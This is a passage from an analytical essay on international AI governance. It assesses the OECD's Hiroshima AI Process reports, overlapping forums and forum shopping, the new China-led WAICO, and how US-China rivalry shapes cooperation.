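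Most of the recent growth has come from organisations that do not build such models. Ten of the 19 that reported for the first time in 2026 are French, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Cohere, a Canadian company, is the only well-known developer of large language models among the 19. The OECD had encouraged this. In May it launched a second version of the questionnaire, meant to be easier for small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). The new version separates model developers from companies that only use AI, and it covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, and about 20 of them had published a report by the end of November.

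More reports from small firms may improve ordinary AI management, but they add little to what governments know about the most capable systems. The total number of reports is therefore a poor measure of progress on advanced AI risk.

### What the reports contain

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed independent assessment of reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses from researchers, companies, officials and campaign groups, and interviewed some of the people involved. They consider the framework a significant advance, and one of them is a former American ambassador to the OECD, so their criticisms do not come from opponents of the project.

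Critics mainly complain that readers cannot compare or check the reports. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. Most organisations did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. Many described red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but few gave results such as error rates. These problems arose partly because a company could answer many of the questions by confirming that it had a policy.

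The reports contain surprisingly little on severe risks. Some developers of large models referred readers to safety frameworks and other documents on their own websites and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the most public scrutiny may give less detail than others, even though they have the most resources to provide it. Telecommunications and IT firms described their ethics committees and legal reviews at length but said little about the risks of frontier models.

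Following the links does not solve the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that developers' frameworks may be more useful for improving their own risk management than for holding them to account. The frameworks leave much to the developer's discretion and put off specifying important details, so a regulator has little to verify.

The second version of the questionnaire is better, but *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, points out that the OECD still does not ask which AI risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could describe its whole process for managing risk without naming a risk. The study recommends reporting against a fixed list of controls, such as the 72 types of practice in the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, so that readers can compare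 companies with each other and over time.

The OECD's own account is more favourable. OECD (2025) found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, but it relied on what companies reported, which OECD staff do not verify.

Yearly reports are also too slow to serve as warnings. The OECD lists Anthropic's second report under the second quarter of 2026 but gives its publication date as 2 October. On 30 July, Anthropic had already disclosed through its own channels the break-ins that occurred during its tests.

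The framework has helped in a limited way. It produced the first structured set of public reports on how AI companies manage risk, which governments can build on if they decide to require better answers. Bogen and colleagues also found that writing a report could help a company clarify who is responsible for what and find gaps in its policies. That benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is largely self-reported, and no study seems to have compared companies' safety practices before and after they joined.

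### The case against so many forums

The Hiroshima reports, the UN panel, ITU's standards and UNESCO's Recommendation come from different organisations, none of which has authority over the others. Political scientists call such a set of overlapping institutions a regime complex. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Geith and co-authors coded more than a hundred institutions working on AI governance and found them concentrated in Europe and only weakly divided by function.

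This much overlap is not necessarily harmful. A 2023 research agenda by Tallberg and co-authors, which Guey and colleagues also discuss, separates mapping and explaining AI governance from judging it. Cihon, Maas and Kemp tried to judge it in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) by looking at the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

One danger they discuss is forum shopping, in which a government or company takes an issue to whichever body is likely to give it the best result. In the dispute over intellectual property and trade, developing countries wanted the rules discussed at a UN trade body, but richer countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over their protests. Weak states can also change forums, but the United States, which has enough power to bring others along,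 has led most of the successful moves.

Similar moves have happened in AI governance. The United States rejected the Franco-Canadian panel, then accepted a partnership hosted by the OECD, in which experts had a weaker role. Companies also choose between forums. Cihon and colleagues noticed that leading AI firms sent people to the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. It is harder to show that these choices lowered safety standards, because a government that disliked a strict forum might otherwise have stayed and blocked it.

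The number of AI meetings also strains small delegations. Between June 2025 and November 2026, a government that wanted a say on AI could have sent people to Bangkok for UNESCO's forum, to Baku and Doha for ITU's conferences, and to Geneva for the UN Dialogue, besides answering the secretariats' surveys. Environmental lawyers call the same problem in their field "treaty congestion". Campaign groups have even less money for travel, and the secretariats all compete for the same scarce machine-learning specialists. Nobody appears to have measured how many hours officials spend on these meetings and surveys, or what they would otherwise have done with the time.

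Organisations may also steer governments towards subjects that suit their old mandates. The summary of the first UN Dialogue covered development, access and human rights but not loss of control. But many governments wanted to discuss the subjects it covered anyway, and the UN's scientific panel gave severe risks a prominent place. The evidence shows what the organisations worked on, but whether they drew attention away from severe risks can only be inferred, because that depends on what ministers would have discussed without them.

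Separate bodies can even work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries replaced ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These turned out to seriously harm the climate, which other treaties cover, and governments took decades to change the Protocol. By contrast, the WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A central AI body with similar influence could make other organisations take safety into account. So far, the four secretariats' texts on AI differ in emphasis but do not seem to contradict each other as badly as the ozone and climate rules did.

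### What a single body might do worse

Creating a central body could take too long. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years and then waited another eight for it to enter into force. Trade talks became slower as more countries joined them. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties more than seven years to agree on a 38% cut. The OECD, by contrast, launched the Hiroshima reports within a year of the G7's request. It could do so partly because participation was voluntary and the questions were easy to answer, which also made the reports less substantive.

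A body with nearly universal membership may also have to accept weak rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. Cihon and colleagues call this the dilemma of breadth and depth. An AI organisation that both the United States and China were willing to join might not be allowed to inspect either country's developers.

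Centralisation also makes lobbying cheaper, because a company has to influence only one organisation. But defenders of fragmentation should not overstate this advantage. A large company can afford to send people to every forum, while its critics often cannot, so several weak organisations may be as easy to capture as one strong one.

The better argument for having several forums is that work can continue in one when another is blocked. In 2026 the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel, but American developers still reported to the OECD. China is outside the OECD, yet two Chinese researchers sit on the UN panel. No single organisation has both American companies' reports and Chinese scientists' participation, so governments would probably have lost one of these if they had put all their AI work into either the UN or the OECD.

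Competing bodies can also try different methods and copy what works, an approach its advocates call polycentric governance. The world trade system grew partly in this way, as many separate agreements came together in the WTO, but this took decades, which may be too slow for AI. There is some sign of learning within the OECD, whose staff revised the Hiroshima questions after one round. It is much harder to find evidence that one secretariat abandoned a method because another's worked better.

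Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would block better attempts. They propose monitoring whether existing bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps. In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts and colleagues recommend strengthening existing institutions and the links between them, because competition between states makes an ambitious new institution unrealistic.

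By those three standards, the four secretariats do best on avoiding open conflict. They coordinate to some extent, through joint courses, shared databases and working groups. They have done least to fill the gaps. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues cited AI-enabled cyberwarfare and machines that outperform people at every task as examples of subjects that international law did not clearly cover. None of the four has since produced binding rules on either.

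### Would governments have built a dedicated body?

Secretariats might have hindered cooperation even if they did their work well, because taking up AI early may have given governments an excuse not to create an organisation with real powers. Nobody can know for certain what would have happened without them, but some episodes give clues.

The OECD probably helped cooperation on the Franco-Canadian panel, because the United States came to support the idea while favouring the OECD as host. Without the OECD, the result would more likely have been no partnership at all than a stronger one. The OECD may still have made it easier for the other G7 governments to accept a weaker partnership.

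Governments also created new arrangements after the OECD, UNESCO and ITU had begun their AI work. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, South Korea and Britain followed with one in Seoul, and several governments set up an international network of AI safety institutes. But they did not create a treaty organisation with inspectors. They may not have wanted one, or existing institutions may have reduced the pressure to found one.

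The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a more direct test because its founders created a new intergovernmental body. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Membership had reached 38 by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to another Xinhua report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026).

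WAICO will have a council that takes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, and it is outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities:

- building AI capacity, especially in developing countries
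- matching countries' needs with available technology and encouraging joint industrial projects
- supporting the UN's role in AI governance

SESEC's list of the first 37 members includes Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Brazil, but no G7 country.

WAICO is strong evidence that the older secretariats did not make a new organisation impossible. A powerful sponsor took it from proposal to signature in a year, even though at least four international bodies were already working in the field. But it is only weak evidence that governments would have built a safety organisation if the field had been empty. The agreement lists making AI safe among its aims, though its priorities are mainly access, training and industry. A body set up to share technology may have little interest in deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

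Before the signing, Guey and colleagues compared the proposed organisation with 14 other AI institutions and texts. They rated how strongly each emphasised certain principles, giving each principle a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and then calculated

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

WAICO scored +2, UNESCO's Recommendation +1, the UN panel and Dialogue 0, the OECD principles −1 and the Hiroshima process −1.5. WAICO was also open to any sovereign state, with no test of political values. Apart from an earlier Chinese declaration, nothing else in the sample combined nearly universal membership with such a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development.

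The scores usefully describe what each body emphasises, but the formula counts development and safety against each other. A body that gave full weight to both would therefore get the same contribution from them as one that ignored both. The comparison also used WAICO's stated plans, because WAICO had no record to assess.

Guey and colleagues see WAICO as an example of dissatisfied states creating a new institution to compete with older ones. On this reading, the Western-led bodies helped prompt the creation of a dedicated organisation because their membership rules and priorities left many countries out. This is plausible, but it is inferred from founding documents rather than from evidence of what Chinese officials discussed. *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, suggests other benefits for China, such as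 a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN and new channels for deploying Chinese AI.

The two camps overlap somewhat, since Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI at the OECD. These countries could pass information between the two organizations, or use their dual membership to get a better offer from each. WAICO is too new for anyone to know which they will do.

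### Rivalry between the great powers

Cihon and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the number of forums matters little, and that cooperation is weak because the United States and China each want to lead in AI and do not trust each other. Organisations such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund became powerful with American support, so their success may owe more to American power than to the advantages of a central body. States with a technological lead have also broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a treaty on cyberwarfare.

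The autonomous weapons talks support this explanation. Governments have held them mainly in one forum, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and progress there was so slow that campaigners threatened to take the issue elsewhere. Having a main forum was not enough to produce an agreement that the strongest military powers disliked.

*Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* (Romero and Patrick, 2026) finds that the second Trump administration has not simply rejected international institutions, and that its record varies by subject and organisation. Its record with organisations working on AI is also mixed. The administration opposed the UN panel and announced that it would leave UNESCO, but it stayed in ITU and supported an American to run it. Rivalry with China may explain much of this, but so may dislike of regulation or of particular UN programmes.

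The UN panel also shows that rival countries can still cooperate in some ways. Scientists from the United States, China and Russia put their names to a report that described the difficulty of controlling highly autonomous systems. Agreeing on a description is easier than accepting limits, because it requires a government to give up almost nothing and does not slow its companies down.

The Hiroshima reports are weak because the companies' answers remain voluntary and unverified. A simple possible explanation is that the companies did not want to reveal more and the governments did not want to force them. Bogen and colleagues found some support for the first part of this explanation, since companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose weaknesses in their practices. Rivalry and fragmentation do not explain the weakness very well, because the G7 countries are mostly allies, China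 has no vote among them, and one secretariat runs the whole system. Rivalry could still have an indirect effect if G7 governments fear that stricter demands would put their own companies behind Chinese ones.

OECD staff could have proposed tougher questions, and it is unclear whether they did. But they could not have compelled companies to answer or inspected their offices to check the answers. The governments that asked for the framework have the legal power to make companies in their own countries answer questions and allow inspections, and they would not need China's agreement to do so.
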